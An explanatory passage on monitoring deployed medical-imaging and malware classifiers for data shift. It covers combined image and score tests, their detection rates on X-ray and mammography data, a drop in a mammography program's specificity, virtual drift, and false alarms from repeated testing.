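A hospital without outcomes can still check whether and how its images have changed. Roschewitz and colleagues combined two tests for this. One compares the classifier's scores on the hospital's images with its scores on a labelled reference set. The other compares the two sets of images, using summaries from a network trained on unlabelled everyday photographs.

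In batches of 1,000 PadChest X-rays, the image test always detected a change in the mix of scanners or in the share of women, but it detected a rise in pneumonia from 4% to 20% only 65% of the time. The score test was better at detecting changes in prevalence and worse at detecting the other shifts. Together, the two tests detected nearly every shift.

To identify the cause, the program estimates the new prevalence from the classifier's scores, resamples the reference set to match it, and compares the images again. If the difference between the images disappears, prevalence explains the change. If it remains, the scanner or the patients have changed, and a further comparison of the scores shows whether prevalence changed too.

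With 500 images, or 250 mammography exams, the program correctly identified 91% of prevalence shifts and 87% of scanner or population shifts on average. When the share of women and the prevalence changed together, it was right 75% of the time. These are good results for a method that needs no new diagnoses, but they come from resampled public data instead of a working hospital. The method also can't distinguish a new scanner from a new mix of patients, so staff would have to check the equipment records.

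The shifts in prevalence were also far larger than those likely in a screening programme. If breast cancer rose from 5 to 10 cases per 1,000 women, a batch of 500 would contain only two or three extra cancers.

### A fall in specificity in Britain

The performance of Google's mammography program fell in its live run in the winter of 2023–24, when it flagged 113 of every 1,000 women at one service and 123 at another.

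If 17 of every 1,000 women at these services had cancer, as in the older data, and the program caught them all, it would still have raised 96 false alarms per 1,000 women at one service and 106 at the other. Its specificity would then have been at most about 0.90 and 0.89, down from 0.943. Some of the drop may reflect differences between services rather than change over time, since the older figure covers five services.

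The hospitals could see this problem before any cancer diagnoses came in, because the share of women flagged is available the same day. Since the AUC had not changed, the useful metric to predict would have been specificity at the fixed threshold.

### Alarms without a loss of accuracy

A test can detect a change in the inputs even when the classifier isn't making more errors. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* uses the term virtual drift for a change in the inputs that leaves the relation between inputs and labels the same. Virtual drift can still lower accuracy if the classifier handles the new inputs badly. But if a hospital moves half its patients to a second scanner whose images the classifier handles equally well, the image test will raise an alarm and accuracy will stay the same. Accuracy may even improve, as it did when the pneumonia classifiers moved from Philips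 to IDC X-rays.

In a larger example, from malware detection, Kamol and colleagues found that harmless apps had changed more than malicious ones since 2013. Yet in Haque and colleagues' tests, which drew on the same archive of apps, LightGBM's false alarms fell from 2.7% to 1.3% while it missed more and more malware. A company that judged by the size of the change would have worried about false alarms instead of missed malware. This doesn't always happen. *Towards a Fair Comparison and Realistic Evaluation Framework of Android Malware Detectors* reports that false alarms rose on apps from 2016 to 2019.

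Some alarms happen by chance. If nothing changes and a hospital runs a test at the usual 5% level every month, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. With enough images in a batch, the test will also detect differences too small to matter.

A degradation curve can help a hospital decide how urgent an alarm is. If noise has risen from severity 1 to severity 2 and the curve is flat between those levels, the hospital can keep using the classifier while it collects outcomes for a random sample of patients. If the curve drops steeply there, radiologists should check the classifier's decisions straight away. A month without alarms doesn't prove that accuracy has held. In a programme where 0.5% of women have cancer, a new type of tumour that the classifier always misses would hardly change the overall distribution of images or scores.
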